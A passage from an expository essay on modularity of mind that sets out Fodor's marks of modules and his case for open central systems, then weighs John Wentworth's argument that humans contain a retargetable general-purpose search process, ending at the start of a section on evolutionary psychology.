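# Central systems and massive modularity: is there a single general-purpose reasoner in the human mind?

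## What modules and central systems are

Modularity of mind is the idea that the mind consists, at least in part, of distinct mechanisms that each have their own job. Many philosophers and psychologists accept some version of it for seeing and hearing, but it is more contentious for thinking. A person who does sums, judges a friend's motives and plans a journey may be using a single general-purpose reasoner for all three tasks, or several reasoners, each suited to its own kind of problem.

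The dispute is about the mechanisms that use knowledge, though everyone agrees that people know different things about numbers, friends and railways. Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, illustrates the distinction between knowledge and mechanism with arithmetic. Someone asked for 7 plus 12 says 19, partly because of what they know about numbers. But knowledge alone produces no behaviour, so they must also have a mechanism that works out what follows from it. The question is whether the same mechanism also works out what follows from what they know about their friends.

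The philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote his 1983 book to revive faculty psychology, an old tradition that explains mental life by many different kinds of psychological mechanism. He concluded that perception and language are modular but thought is not. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, evolutionary psychologists who use evolutionary biology to study the structure of the mind, argued for specialised reasoning mechanisms in *The Adapted Mind* (1992). *Evolutionary Psychology and Conceptual Integration* (Cosmides, Tooby and Barkow, 1992) presents that volume as an introduction to the new field for a wider scientific audience. In 1994 the anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed massive modularity, the thesis that the mind consists wholly or mostly of modules, including the parts that reason and plan. He calls it an "extremist thesis" in *In defense of massive modularity* (2001). Fodor attacked the idea in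 *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), and the philosopher Peter Carruthers gave it its fullest defence in *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006). More recently, *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* (Pietraszewski and Wertz, 2021) argues that the dispute rests on a confusion, and *Making sense of the modularity debate* (Egeland, 2024) replies that the disagreement is real.

### Fodor's nine marks

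Fodor does not define a module strictly. A mechanism counts as one if it has most of nine features to an interesting degree, and some of the nine weigh more than others. Here they are in Fodor's order, with examples mostly from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009):

1. Domain specificity: the mechanism deals with one restricted subject matter, such as colours, faces or the structure of sentences.
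2. Mandatory operation: it runs whenever the right stimulus arrives, whatever the person wants. English speakers cannot hear spoken English as mere noise.
3. Limited central accessibility: the person can report the result but not the steps. A listener grasps what a sentence means and has no awareness of the analysis of sounds and grammar that came before.
4. Speed: it finishes in about half a second or less. People who repeat speech aloud as they hear it can lag by only a quarter of a second, roughly one syllable.
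5. Informational encapsulation: while it works, it cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind.
6. Shallow outputs: it delivers everyday categories such as "dog" or "chair", and nothing as theoretical as "proton".
7. Fixed neural architecture: it runs on its own particular brain circuitry.
8. Characteristic breakdown: damage to it produces a specific pattern of loss, such as an inability to recognise faces.
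9. Characteristic development: it matures in a set order and at a set pace. Children everywhere produce single words at about twelve months and complex grammar at about twenty-four.

Fodor treats encapsulation as the most important mark of a module. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1985) explains why by comparing perception with a reflex and with a game of chess. If an old friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink without any inference, however certain you are that this friend would never hurt you. Choosing a chess move takes a great deal of inference and depends on beliefs and wishes of every kind, including whether the player is trying to win. Fodor argues that perception must involve inference, as chess does, because the light that reaches the eye does not by itself settle what is out there. But perception is also like the blink, because its inferences can use only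 a limited stock of information, much as a special-purpose computer might have access only to its own database.

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but one ends in arrowheads and the other in fins that splay outwards, and the line with the splayed fins looks longer. It still looks longer to someone who has measured both lines and knows they are equal, and wanting the illusion to go away does not help. So whatever mechanism produces the impression of length cannot use what the person knows or wants. Fodor thinks this makes good biological sense, since an animal that saw what it hoped or expected to see would not live long.

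Encapsulation also explains several of the other marks of modules. A mechanism with little information to search can be fast. A mechanism unaffected by what the person wants will run whether or not the person wants it to. Fast processing that takes little computation tends to yield shallow results.

It is still unclear how far perception is encapsulated. The illusion shows only that some perceptual processes are closed to some beliefs, and Fodor claims no more than that for it. Some evidence counts against encapsulation. People who see a single flash while hearing two beeps often report two flashes, and it is hard to name one specialised mechanism that would handle both the light and the sound. Other apparent counterexamples are weaker. In one experiment that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged it to be farther away than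 people who had thrown a light one did, which suggested that effort had changed what they saw. The effect vanished in a later experiment when people were told to go strictly by how the distance looked, so it had probably come from their judgement of how hard the target was to hit.

### Four properties that come apart

Much of the argument over modules fails to distinguish between encapsulation, domain specificity, functional specialisation and innateness. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, domain specificity limits what a mechanism can take as input, whereas encapsulation limits what information it can use while processing that input. Functional specialisation means that evolution or learning has shaped the mechanism to do a particular job well. A mechanism is innate if the course of its development is set from within rather than by learning.

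A person who has gathered mushrooms for thirty years might have a mental mechanism for telling the edible ones from the poisonous. It is domain specific because it responds only to mushrooms. Long practice has tuned it to its job, so it is functionally specialised but not innate. It may or may not be encapsulated. If its output can change because the forager remembers that a neighbour fell ill last autumn, or that a factory once dumped waste in the wood, it is not encapsulated. If it can draw only on its own store of facts about caps, gills and smells, it is encapsulated, even if nothing else about it differs. If this encapsulated mechanism could also take in questions on any subject, it would be input-unrestricted and no longer domain specific. It would still be encapsulated, and useless for almost all of those questions, because it would have only mushroom facts to answer them with.

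A real perceptual process can also be encapsulated even though experience affects it. Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion varies with age and culture. In studies from the 1960s, Western adults were more prone to it than adults elsewhere, and some hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari were nearly immune. This counts against the view that this part of vision owes nothing to experience. It doesn't count against encapsulation, because learning that the lines are equal doesn't change how they look, even though growing up among certain kinds of shapes may.

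Memory, as faculty psychologists traditionally conceived it, is functionally specialised but not domain specific. Its function is to retain information about any subject.

The sides define "module" by different items on this list. All mean at least a distinct mental mechanism with its own job. Fodor also requires encapsulation, and he takes it for granted that thinking involves many parts with different functions. For many evolutionary psychologists functional specialisation is enough, and Barrett and Kurzban complain in *Modularity in cognition* (2006) that critics keep attacking this broader notion as if it were Fodor's. Carruthers would rather leave the definition open at the start, because he thinks a proper understanding of scientific terms usually comes from inquiry. He has a point, but an open definition risks letting evidence that reasoning has specialised parts be mistaken for evidence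 that those parts are closed to one another, which would have to be shown separately.

### Input systems and central systems

In Fodor's account of the mind, sense organs turn light and sound into signals. Input systems, which include the mechanisms of perception and language, infer from these signals what is in the world or what somebody has said. They pass the result to central systems, Fodor's name for whatever fixes beliefs and makes decisions, and central systems direct behaviour.

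A traveller looks up at a departure board, and vision and language deliver the information that it reads "9.15 cancelled". The traveller must decide whether to believe the board, and may recall that it was faulty yesterday or notice that passengers are boarding the 9.15. Settling what to believe in light of such evidence is called belief fixation. The traveller then has to decide what to do, perhaps by comparing a slow bus with an expensive taxi and considering whether the meeting matters much. This reasoning about what to do is called practical reasoning.

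Fodor describes these higher processes as the opposite of perception in nearly every respect. They are slow, deep, largely under voluntary control and, most importantly, unencapsulated. His argument for the last point is based on a comparison with science, where a discovery in one field can bear on a question in a very different one.

Fodor uses "central systems" in the plural. He says that so little is known about the higher faculties that one can hardly list them, and offers only "thought" and "problem solving" as likely members. A mind could have several central systems, all of them open to everything the person believes, without having a single system that does all the reasoning. Openness concerns what information a system can use, and it does not settle how many systems there are or whether any of them will serve any goal the person has. Defenders of massive modularity accept that people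 fix beliefs and make decisions, but think that many specialised mechanisms do this between them.

### What a dissociation shows

Brain damage provides some of the most direct evidence for separate mechanisms. Some patients can no longer recognise faces, and others can no longer see motion, though they are otherwise cognitively normal. Psychologists call it a dissociation when one ability fails without another failing, or when one brain region is active without another being active.

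Suppose a stroke leaves a patient able to do sums but unable to judge motives. The patient may have had two reasoners and lost one, or judging motives may be harder, so that any general loss of capacity affects it first. To rule out the second explanation, researchers look for a double dissociation, in which another patient judges motives well but fails at sums. Difficulty alone cannot easily explain both patients. Even then, both may still have the same kind of general reasoner and have lost different stores of knowledge, one about people and the other about numbers.

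In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, Chater and Ganis (1991) considered what happens when a simple electrical system with known parts is systematically damaged. They argue that double dissociations in such a modular system will typically not reveal what its modules are. They had argued earlier that double dissociations can arise even in a system with no separable parts. The clinical evidence is still useful, but going from two separable abilities to two separate mechanisms is an inference to the best explanation, so the alternatives need checking case by case.

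A dissociation is even weaker evidence about a mechanism's other properties, such as whether it evolved for its task. Brain damage can impair reading and leave much else intact, but people learn to read, and writing is far too recent for evolution to have built a mechanism for it.

Brain imaging needs similarly careful interpretation. According to work cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a brain region that responds strongly to faces also responds to cars and birds. This could mean that a single mechanism handles all three, or equally that several mechanisms share the same tissue.

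### Why introspection cannot settle the question

Most people have the impression that a single thinker does their sums, sizes up their friends and plans their journeys, but this impression cannot settle whether the mind has a single reasoner. People are aware of the results of much of their mental processing but not of the steps. They would therefore notice much the same series of thoughts whether one mechanism produced them all or a dozen mechanisms each delivered finished results into awareness.

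A theory of the mind also has to explain the feeling of being a single "I" in charge, which Pietraszewski and Wertz argue is the product of many mechanisms. Egeland rejects their verdict on the modularity dispute but agrees that the unitary self belongs to the level of description at which we speak of agents with beliefs and desires, and that it disappears when we describe the underlying mechanisms. This is a reason not to infer a general-purpose reasoner from the feeling, although one of those mechanisms could be such a reasoner.

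In *Beyond intuition and instinct blindness*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) warn that cognitive psychology will not become a rigorous science while researchers let intuition and folk psychology set their agenda. The warning helps their side of the argument, but it applies to both sides. For example, someone who wants a slice of cake and also wants to lose weight may feel like two people, but that feeling doesn't prove that the mind contains two reasoners.

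Non-introspective evidence does not depend on how thinking seems to the thinker. It includes the effects of brain damage, brain imaging results, and behaviour, such as whether people who reason well about one subject also reason well about another. It also includes theoretical arguments about what a brain could compute in the time it has. The Müller-Lyer illusion counts too, even though it relies on people's reports of what they see. The viewer reports only that one line looks longer. The experimenter compares this report with the viewer's knowledge that the lines are equal in length, and infers that this knowledge never reached the visual mechanism.

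## The claim that people contain a retargetable search process

Some arguments about artificial agents assume that the human mind contains a planner that will work on whatever goal it is given. John Wentworth argues for this in the LessWrong post *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022). His main interest is AI systems. If a trained system contained such a planner, engineers might be able to find it and set its goal directly, a strategy he had proposed shortly before in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He uses people as an example of minds that, in his view, already have one.

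### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It need not solve every possible problem, since no practical process could. The definition covers only planning, not other parts of problem-solving such as gathering information, building a picture of the world and carrying out the plan.

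A process like this is retargetable because changing its goal redirects it. Wentworth's model is A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. A* can look for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, and the same algorithm looks for a different route when given a different start and end point.

To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, A* works out routes from Los Angeles to places on the way, such as San Francisco or Sacramento, rather than writing out many complete routes and comparing them. Each of these is a smaller route-finding problem that the same method can solve. Wentworth thinks search in general works this way. Breaking a problem into subproblems is widely useful, and only a process that accepts many goals can run again on each subproblem.

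There are usually far too many possible plans to examine, so an efficient search needs heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look first. These tend to be specialised, as straight-line distance helps in planning a drive but not in moderating an online debate. If every new task needed its own heuristics, a general search process would be of little use.

Wentworth has two answers to this. The first is that there are general methods for making heuristics, and the best understood is to drop some of the problem's constraints. For example, if you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line, and you can use the length of that line to decide which passages to try first. The second is that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Someone short of time benefits from looking for a free slot first, whether they are planning a meeting,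 a workout or a holiday.

He then argues that selection favours such a process. If a behaviour depends on only a few of a neural network's parameters (its adjustable values), the rest can vary freely, so many different settings produce that behaviour and training is more likely to find one. Wentworth infers that both trained and evolved systems facing varied problems will tend to end up with a few general components rather than many specialised ones.

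This last step is the weakest for human beings. Ivan Vendrov, who found the argument about heuristics persuasive, objected in a comment on the post that standard training favours networks with small parameters, which need not be the networks with the shortest description. Brains do not develop by this kind of training, and Wentworth gives no separate reason to think that natural selection favours compact mechanisms. Selection for efficiency could also favour ready-made heuristics over search, because search takes much more computation, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in the discussion of *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Shah was talking about AI, but brains have limited time and energy too.

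Thane Ruthenis supplied a better argument for the human case, and Wentworth agreed that his own post had lacked it. Creatures often meet situations that are new to all of them, so they cannot have memorised the right response. If failure is fatal, selection will favour those that can work out what to do. This is a good reason to expect people to be versatile, but less reason to expect a single mechanism, since a mind with many mechanisms that together handled the same situations would survive just as well.

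### A list of jobs and a trip to the shops

Wentworth's main evidence about people is a list of jobs done by Benito, who helps run LessWrong. Over a couple of years Benito had to build a prototype office, find housing for thirteen people at two days' notice, deal with neighbours' complaints at a party, ship books abroad in time for Christmas, moderate online debates and organise April Fools' jokes. Wentworth reports that Benito did most of these only once and, as far as a user of the site could tell, did a decent job.

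The list is an informal description of observed behaviour. It concerns one person, and nobody scored the results. The jobs are also more alike than they first seem, since most involve organising people or events for one community. Still, few people would doubt that humans can take on a wide range of unfamiliar jobs and manage them tolerably well.

His other example is someone planning a grocery trip. There are shops all over town, so the choice of shop can wait. The calendar is nearly full, so the planner first looks there for a free time, then picks a shop close to wherever they will be just before or after. But frozen food has to go straight home, so the trip should come towards the end of the day. The planner deals with one constraint at a time and leaves details such as the exact route for later. They never draw up complete trips and throw out the bad ones, a method Wentworth calls "babble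 and prune".

This is Wentworth's reconstruction of what typical reasoning "might" involve. He places most of it below awareness, so it isn't a report of what a shopper noticed. It may well be right, but a shopper who stops at the shop on the way home every Thursday out of habit could buy the same frozen peas at the same hour as one who reasoned this way.

Wentworth accepts that this kind of habit is common. In the thread under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Shah asked whether it would be easy to retarget an adult human's search, given a full understanding of the brain and the power to edit it, and expected that it would not be. Wentworth expected that it would, although the result would be a single-minded creature quite unlike a normal human. He conceded that "most people mostly just operate out of cache", meaning that they act on stored answers, and that if pressed they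 are unsure what to point the search at. On his account, people are capable of retargetable search but seldom use it. Everyday conduct is therefore poor evidence for it, and experiments in which people face new tasks or changed goals matter more.

A later commenter on *The Plan 2025 Update*, a yearly report on Wentworth's research, agrees that people have retargetable search, but only in a more limited sense. The commenter thinks that, after a great deal more philosophy and neuroscience, somebody might be able to edit a person to work on a mathematics problem for ten minutes, much as people do when they decide to try one for interest. Over longer periods, however, the person's habits, drives, principles and ties to other people would reassert themselves. The ten-minute case therefore doesn't show that a mind has a slot for its ultimate goal, into which somebody could write a new one.

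Another participant in the thread replied that people can ask themselves what they would do if they had quite different goals, and that the resulting plans are not much worse than their ordinary ones. This is an introspective report in which people judge their own plans, but an experimenter could have others judge them. The original commenter later became somewhat more hopeful that a person could be retargeted for decades, at least towards a well-defined research problem, and achieve perhaps a tenth of what full effort would produce.

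Benito's jobs fit the narrower reading. He took them on as part of his work, for reasons he already had, and shipping the books did not replace whatever he ultimately wanted from life.

### Five claims in one

The statement that people contain a retargetable search process combines five claims. Wentworth does not separate them, but they need different evidence:

1. The process handles any subject.
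2. It accepts almost any goal.
3. It is one mechanism, as opposed to several that divide the work.
4. It is goal-neutral, which means that it works in the same way whichever goal it receives.
5. It searches for a plan instead of retrieving a stored response.

Being able to accept any goal is different from being able to handle any subject. A car's navigation system accepts any destination but can only plan journeys. Similarly, a chess program might accept the goal of winning, losing or keeping as many pawns as possible, but be useless for finding somebody a flat.

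Versatile behaviour is good evidence that people can deal with many subjects and goals, but much weaker evidence about how many mechanisms they use. Suppose two people each have to find beds for thirteen guests and then calm an angry neighbour. One has a single planner, which uses facts about rents for the first job and facts about the neighbour for the second. The other has one mechanism for places and quantities, another for people's motives, and a simple sorter that recognises each kind of problem and passes it to the right mechanism, but cannot solve any problem itself. Both people house the guests and calm the neighbour. Their results may also match when they ship books and moderate debates, as long as the second person's mechanisms cover those jobs between them.

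The second person even meets Wentworth's definition, which concerns only inputs and outputs. That person's mind, as a whole, accepts a broad range of goals and returns plans that work. A commenter, TurnTrout, suggested "general-purpose planning" as a better name, because "search" brings particular algorithms to mind. Wentworth kept "search" because he expects human planning to resemble those algorithms. His expectation is reasonable, but it goes beyond the definition, and the list of jobs does not test it. In the thread under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he says of Benito that "there's clearly a retargetable search subprocess in there", but the behaviour has not established that there is a subprocess. A defender of massive modularity can accept everything on the list and deny that any one part of Benito did all the planning.

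That defender must still explain how the mind combines results from different specialist systems. Finding beds for thirteen people may depend on prices, distances and which guests cannot share a room, all at once, so a sorter that sends the whole problem to one specialist will not be enough. The results must somehow be combined, which is one of the tasks Carruthers gives to a planning module. A single general planner is only one possible way to combine them.

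The point about subproblems also leaves open whether a single process searches across subjects. When A* looks for a route to Sacramento on the way to Seattle, it reuses a route-finder on a shorter route. This shows why a mechanism for one subject should be retargetable within that subject. The grocery trip, however, involves two different kinds of problem, finding a free hour and choosing a nearby shop. One process might solve both, or a mechanism for time might pass its answer to a mechanism for places.

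Wentworth treats the general inference from behaviour to inner structure as unproved. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), posted about six weeks after his argument for general-purpose search, he asks whether a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small set of outcomes must contain a model of the world and a search process. *Towards a Formalization of the Agent Structure Problem* describes a later project that ended without a theorem showing that it must.

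Alex Flint, replying to Wentworth, pointed out that an animal species may spread into new territory and reshape it over generations, although it is hard to identify a model or a planner in the process. Flint also described how a system that has both could be changed so that they are no longer separate. The changed system starts with a plan, draws a number of possible models of the world, and adjusts the plan a little in light of each one, giving more weight to the models that fit the evidence. After enough repetitions, it should arrive at the same plan as a system that first settles on a picture of the world and then plans, but it never stores an overall picture of the world. It will generally need more computation, and Flint notes that the most efficient version might need separate parts after all. If somebody proved that, versatile behaviour within a brain's limits would become much better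 evidence about what the brain contains.

A process that accepts every goal may still not be goal-neutral, because it might serve some goals much better than others. A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics for winning. Someone could set its search to maximise the number of pawns instead, but its heuristics and stored table of endgames would be useless. The same commenter remarks that people are much better at pursuing status than at constructing large cubes of iron, though in theory they can pursue either. But people have far more practice at pursuing status, and a goal-neutral planner that knew a lot about social life and little about metalworking would show the same gap. To test goal-neutrality, an experimenter would have to change the goal while keeping the relevant knowledge the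 same.

The remaining claim, that people search instead of retrieving, is hard to establish from behaviour alone. Any finite record of behaviour could in principle come from a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each situation with a response. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* shows how a limit on size can rule out such a table. Suppose a program has given the right output for *k* inputs, and all the inputs and outputs differ from one another. A table would need 2*k* entries, each with its own code, which takes at least 2*k* × log₂(2*k*) bits even with the best possible compression. For a thousand inputs the minimum is nearly 22,000 bits, so a 10,000-bit program that answers all of them correctly cannot be using a lookup table.

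No brain can store a response to every situation it could meet, so nobody is purely a lookup table. But this rules out only the extreme case. One commenter on that post observes that most real programs mix calculation with stored answers, and a mind could store many general responses and adapt them slightly to each situation.

Working out a new answer also doesn't always involve search. Oliver Sourbut objected that Wentworth's definition seems to include the standard formula for fitting a straight line to a set of measurements. The formula works on endless new problems, but it calculates the answer directly, without proposing or weighing alternatives. Sourbut would keep the word "search" for processes that evaluate proposals. By that stricter definition, someone sending books abroad for the first time might search very little. They could remember how they posted a parcel last year, calculate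 the postage, and compare options only if the courier is closed until January.

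## Fodor's case for open central systems

Someone sending books abroad has to form beliefs about couriers and closing times before there are any plans to compare. Fodor's best-known argument about thinking concerns how people form beliefs, and it has little to do with how they plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out in numbered steps, which come to this:

1. Central systems fix beliefs.
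2. Belief fixation is isotropic and Quinean.
3. No informationally encapsulated system can carry out a process like that.
4. Modules are informationally encapsulated.
5. So central systems are not modular.

Fodor more or less defines central systems as whatever fixes beliefs, and modules as encapsulated. It is also hard to see how an encapsulated system could fix beliefs. If any belief might be relevant, a system that can consult only its own small stock will sometimes lack the one it needs. So whether the argument works against Fodor's kind of module depends on whether belief fixation is isotropic and Quinean.

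### Isotropic and Quinean belief

Belief fixation is isotropic if any belief may in principle bear on any other. Fodor's example is that botany constrains astronomy, if only somebody could think of a way to connect them. Carruthers has used two subjects that people have actually connected, solar physics and evolutionary theory.

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated that the Sun had probably lit the Earth for less than 100 million years. He assumed that its heat came from matter falling together under gravity. Darwin thought natural selection had needed far longer, so an estimate from physics counted as evidence against a theory in biology. The conflict was resolved in the twentieth century, when physicists worked out that nuclear fusion could keep the Sun shining for billions of years. A mechanism that could use only facts about living things would have missed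 both the problem and its solution.

Belief fixation is Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, if support for a belief depends on properties of the whole belief system. Fodor's examples are simplicity, plausibility and conservatism, the policy of not changing beliefs without good reason. For example, astronomers in the 1840s knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. An unseen planet might be pulling on it, or Newton's law of gravitation might be slightly wrong. Either idea could fit the observations of Uranus, so those observations alone gave no reason to prefer one. But Newton's law also explained the tides, the orbit of the Moon and the return of comets, and changing it would have meant reworking all of that. The unseen planet was therefore the better hypothesis, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where the calculations had put it.

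Fodor's later book, *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, contains a more everyday example, which Ludwig and Schneider (2008) examine in detail in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. Nobody could tell from the thought alone how much it will complicate a plan. Fodor went further and concluded that computation as usually understood cannot explain such thinking, a claim that Ludwig and Schneider reject.

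A system could be isotropic without being Quinean, just as a clerk could fetch any file in a building, one at a time, without ever judging how well the files fit together.

### The analogy with science

Fodor's evidence, like these examples, comes from science. He argues that scientific confirmation is isotropic and Quinean, and that ordinary belief fixation resembles it. In a commentary published alongside Fodor's 1985 précis, the psychologist Barry Schwartz explained that the comparison is appealing because scientists gather data, draw inferences and test hypotheses in public, whereas a single thinker does all this out of sight.

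The précis contains no experiment on reasoning that would support the comparison. Fodor writes that his book "assumes" the similarity, and he adds that scientific discovery and higher thought are both deeply mysterious. For perception, but not for thinking, he lists three conditions that an experiment must meet to count against encapsulation. It must show the influence of information from outside the module, the influence must be on perception itself and not on a later judgement, and the system tested must be the one that normally carries out perception.

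Another commentator, the psychologist Robert Sternberg, complained that Fodor had dismissed decades of research on thought in about ten pages and relied instead on his view of the philosophy of science. Fodor replied that the book was "a potboiler", meant to get people thinking about an alternative, and that most of its arguments were illustrations. He admitted that he cared more about issues than about facts.

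Wilson (2004), in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, makes the same complaint about the missing research and adds a deeper one. Fodor treats simplicity and conservatism as parts of rationality, but a standard of rationality describes how people ought to think, and they may not meet it. Even if people are in fact slow to give up their beliefs, that is a result of their thinking, and the process behind it need not survey the whole belief system. Some mechanism might weigh each proposed change against everything else the person believes. But people would be just as slow to change their minds if they followed a local rule and kept every old belief until something that happened to come to mind contradicted it.

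Wilson's objection weakens the claim that belief is Quinean more than the claim that it is isotropic, because a simple rule can imitate conservatism, whereas using a fact about the Sun to assess a belief about finches requires some access to facts about the Sun.

Other commentators on the précis objected that real thinking is much narrower than the analogy suggests. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that scientists looking for evidence do not consider every domain they could observe, and the psychologist Jerome Kagan noted that much everyday problem-solving is short-sighted. Fodor conceded much of this. He agreed that nobody runs through their beliefs one by one, and wrote that all of them must somehow have an influence "without each standing up and being counted". He also accepted that rules of thumb seal off people's working estimates of how well the evidence supports a claim, both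 in science and in ordinary thought. But he argued that a theory of thinking should idealise away from such limits, as a physicist might begin by ignoring friction.

The idealisation is reasonable if the question is what a thinker is able to use, because encapsulation is an inability to use certain information. If somebody uses a distant belief even once, they are able to use it, and repeated failures to do so may show only that they seldom use it. The idealisation is less reasonable as support for the claim that *any* belief can bear on any other. A few successes cannot establish that, and some of the failures might be due to real barriers in the mind.

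### How open individual thought has to be

Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, argues that Fodor makes thinking look more puzzling than it is by modelling it on science. Science is public and social, relies on books, diagrams and written records, and changes over months, years or centuries, whereas individual thought is private, often has no outside support and takes seconds or minutes. For decades, people with different kinds of training discussed in print the problem that the age of the Sun posed for evolutionary theory, but that doesn't show that anybody could have connected the two alone in an afternoon.

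This is a good objection to the analogy, but Carruthers admits that it makes Fodor's problem easier without removing it. Hunters who find a scuff-mark in the dust consider several animals that could have left it and settle on the most plausible. Carruthers's list of what makes an explanation good includes simplicity and coherence with surrounding beliefs, both of which the hunters can judge without a library.

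Carruthers also describes how an unaided person might check a new claim. Someone told that buffaloes are dangerous searches memory for beliefs about buffaloes and beliefs about harmless things, looking for a direct clash. Meanwhile, specialised mechanisms produce inferences from the claim, and these prompt further searches. This check draws on more than one subject without going through every belief. It would work well for the buffalo claim, but it might easily miss a link as indirect as the one between sunlight and natural selection, because it depends on shared concepts or on somebody having already drawn the right inference.

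Fodor's defenders can reply that this is enough openness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument requires only that central processes be relatively global, even if they are less global than science, and this is hard to deny. The reply succeeds, but it supports a weaker conclusion. A mechanism that draws on any outside information while it works is not encapsulated in Fodor's sense, so even a little openness shows that central systems are not modules of his kind. It doesn't show that any system has access to everything the person believes. A mind with forty mechanisms, each able to consult some of the information held by the others, would also be open in this sense.

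Carruthers's position is close to this. His modules may use some outside information but not all of it, and Fodor's argument doesn't apply to such modules. Carruthers argues separately that brains need a limit like this to finish their computations in time.

Sternberg suggested that the line between closed and open processes might fall elsewhere, because in his view a process becomes modular when it becomes automatic. Most perception is automatic by adulthood, and with enough practice driving, reading or solving physics problems can become automatic too. If Sternberg is right, a physicist may reach a conclusion by a closed routine while a student has to think the same problem through. Fodor resisted the comparison, saying that the differences between modules and expertise were far more interesting than the similarities, but he did not explain what the differences were. Sternberg's proposal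 allows the student's reasoning to be quite open, but it suggests that belief fixation may not be open or closed as a whole, and that practice can move a particular kind of judgement from open to closed.

### The First Law and the brain

Fodor concluded from this that the more global a cognitive process is, the less anybody understands it. He called this the "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science".

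One of Fodor's two reasons was that successful sciences isolate simple subsystems that behave much the same on their own as they do within the larger system. A vision scientist can study how people see colour without a theory of how they form opinions. But if any belief may bear on any other, nobody can isolate one part of belief fixation and expect it to behave as before.

Fodor's other reason concerned the brain. He thought that distinct neural structure often goes with restrictions on the flow of information. A system that uses only certain information can have its own fixed wiring. Where every process has more or less free access to all the data, he expected "neural equipotentiality", meaning that no area of tissue is specially suited to one part of the work. He therefore expected little from a neuropsychology of thought. When the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne brought up the brain in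 another commentary on the précis, Fodor replied that central processes had no neural architecture "so far as anybody knows".

Fodor's prediction about the brain is the most testable part of his position, and later work on frontal and parietal regions that become more active during many kinds of hard task bears directly on it. But the prediction is only loosely tied to his argument about belief. A region with a definite location and structure could still receive information from everywhere, as a telephone exchange does, so finding one would refute the prediction without refuting his claim about openness.

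Fodor took the textbooks of 1985 as evidence for his First Law. He quoted one commentator who said that their chapters on perception and language were rich in content, while those on thought and reasoning had probably changed little in twenty years. Two other commentators, the computer scientists Roger Schank and Larry Hunter, thought there had been a great deal of progress in that time. Looking back after 35 years, Murphy (2019) judged in *On Fodor's First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science* that massive advances on topics such as decision making and analogy had clearly falsified Fodor's prediction. Murphy allows that central processes may be messier than perception, but finds no clear argument in Fodor that messy processes cannot be studied.

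Schwartz had suggested how progress of this kind might be an illusion. In ordinary life, the hardest part of a decision is often working out which of the things one knows are relevant. An experimenter who sets a tidy problem about two gambles has already done that part, so the results may describe a central system that the experiment has temporarily turned into something like a module. Fodor said he largely agreed.

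This is a fair warning about what experiments on gambles can show, but it cannot defend the First Law against every counterexample. If explaining a process is enough to show that it was not really global, no discovery could count against the law. Fodor later took a more modest position, in a 1991 passage that Wilson quotes. He denies there that a psychology of central processes is impossible in principle, and says that some problems stay unsolved "until somebody gets some key ideas". So his pessimism was about the state of the science, and it gives no extra support to the claim that central systems are open.

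### What the argument leaves open

Planning requires more than access to information, and Fodor doesn't explain how people come up with possible actions and work out where they would lead. His five-step argument also doesn't establish that there is a single place in the brain where information from the senses comes together, deliberation occurs and behaviour is planned. Ludwig and Schneider describe his central system as a domain-general part of the brain where all of this happens. Fodor may have pictured it that way, and his sailing example does involve a plan. But in the replies published with the précis, he says he suspects that the integration of action may be modular whether or not central processes are, although he probably had in mind the assembling of movements more than the choice of what to do.

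Openness is also compatible with many mechanisms, since they could all draw on the same information. Fodor comes closest to arguing for a single integrating mechanism in his reply to the psychologist Howard Gardner, who had proposed that separate modules or "intelligences" might work together on complex tasks. Fodor doubted that most of the things people can do have modules of their own, and asked whether there could be a special mechanism for mowing lawns. He also thought that getting modules to cooperate typically requires foresight, weighing gains against losses, and learning from feedback, and he did not believe this would happen without something to oversee it. He accepted that fixed wiring might settle some conflicts, for instance by giving speech priority over other sounds, but thought it unlikely to work in general.

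This is a reasonable challenge to Gardner, but it is far from an argument for a single reasoner, since Fodor says only that he doesn't see how Gardner's proposal would work in detail. Fodor later added another challenge, about how problems reach the right module.

Fodor denies none of the five claims that make up the retargetable-search thesis. He asserts a version of the claim that the process handles any subject, since he holds that people can bring information about anything to bear on what they believe. He does not address the claim that the process accepts almost any goal. His chess player can have different aims, but only within one game. He does not address goal-neutrality either. He does not settle whether there is one mechanism, though in his reply to Gardner he leans towards some kind of central integration.

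Fodor rejects the idea that thinking is a collection of scripts, frames and special-purpose rules, which he calls "jumped-up habits", but he doesn't conclude that people search for plans rather than retrieve stored ones. He wrote that the best chess programs of 1985 relied on "big, fast, boring memory searches" because nobody understood how people play chess.

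## The evolutionary case for a mind of specialised mechanisms

Fodor compared the individual thinker with science, where evidence from any field may count. Evolutionary psychologists instead ask which problems of survival and reproduction human ancestors faced repeatedly, and what kind of mental machinery would have evolved to solve them. They expect to find many specialised mechanisms, in reasoning and choice as much as in sight and hearing.

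### No single standard of success

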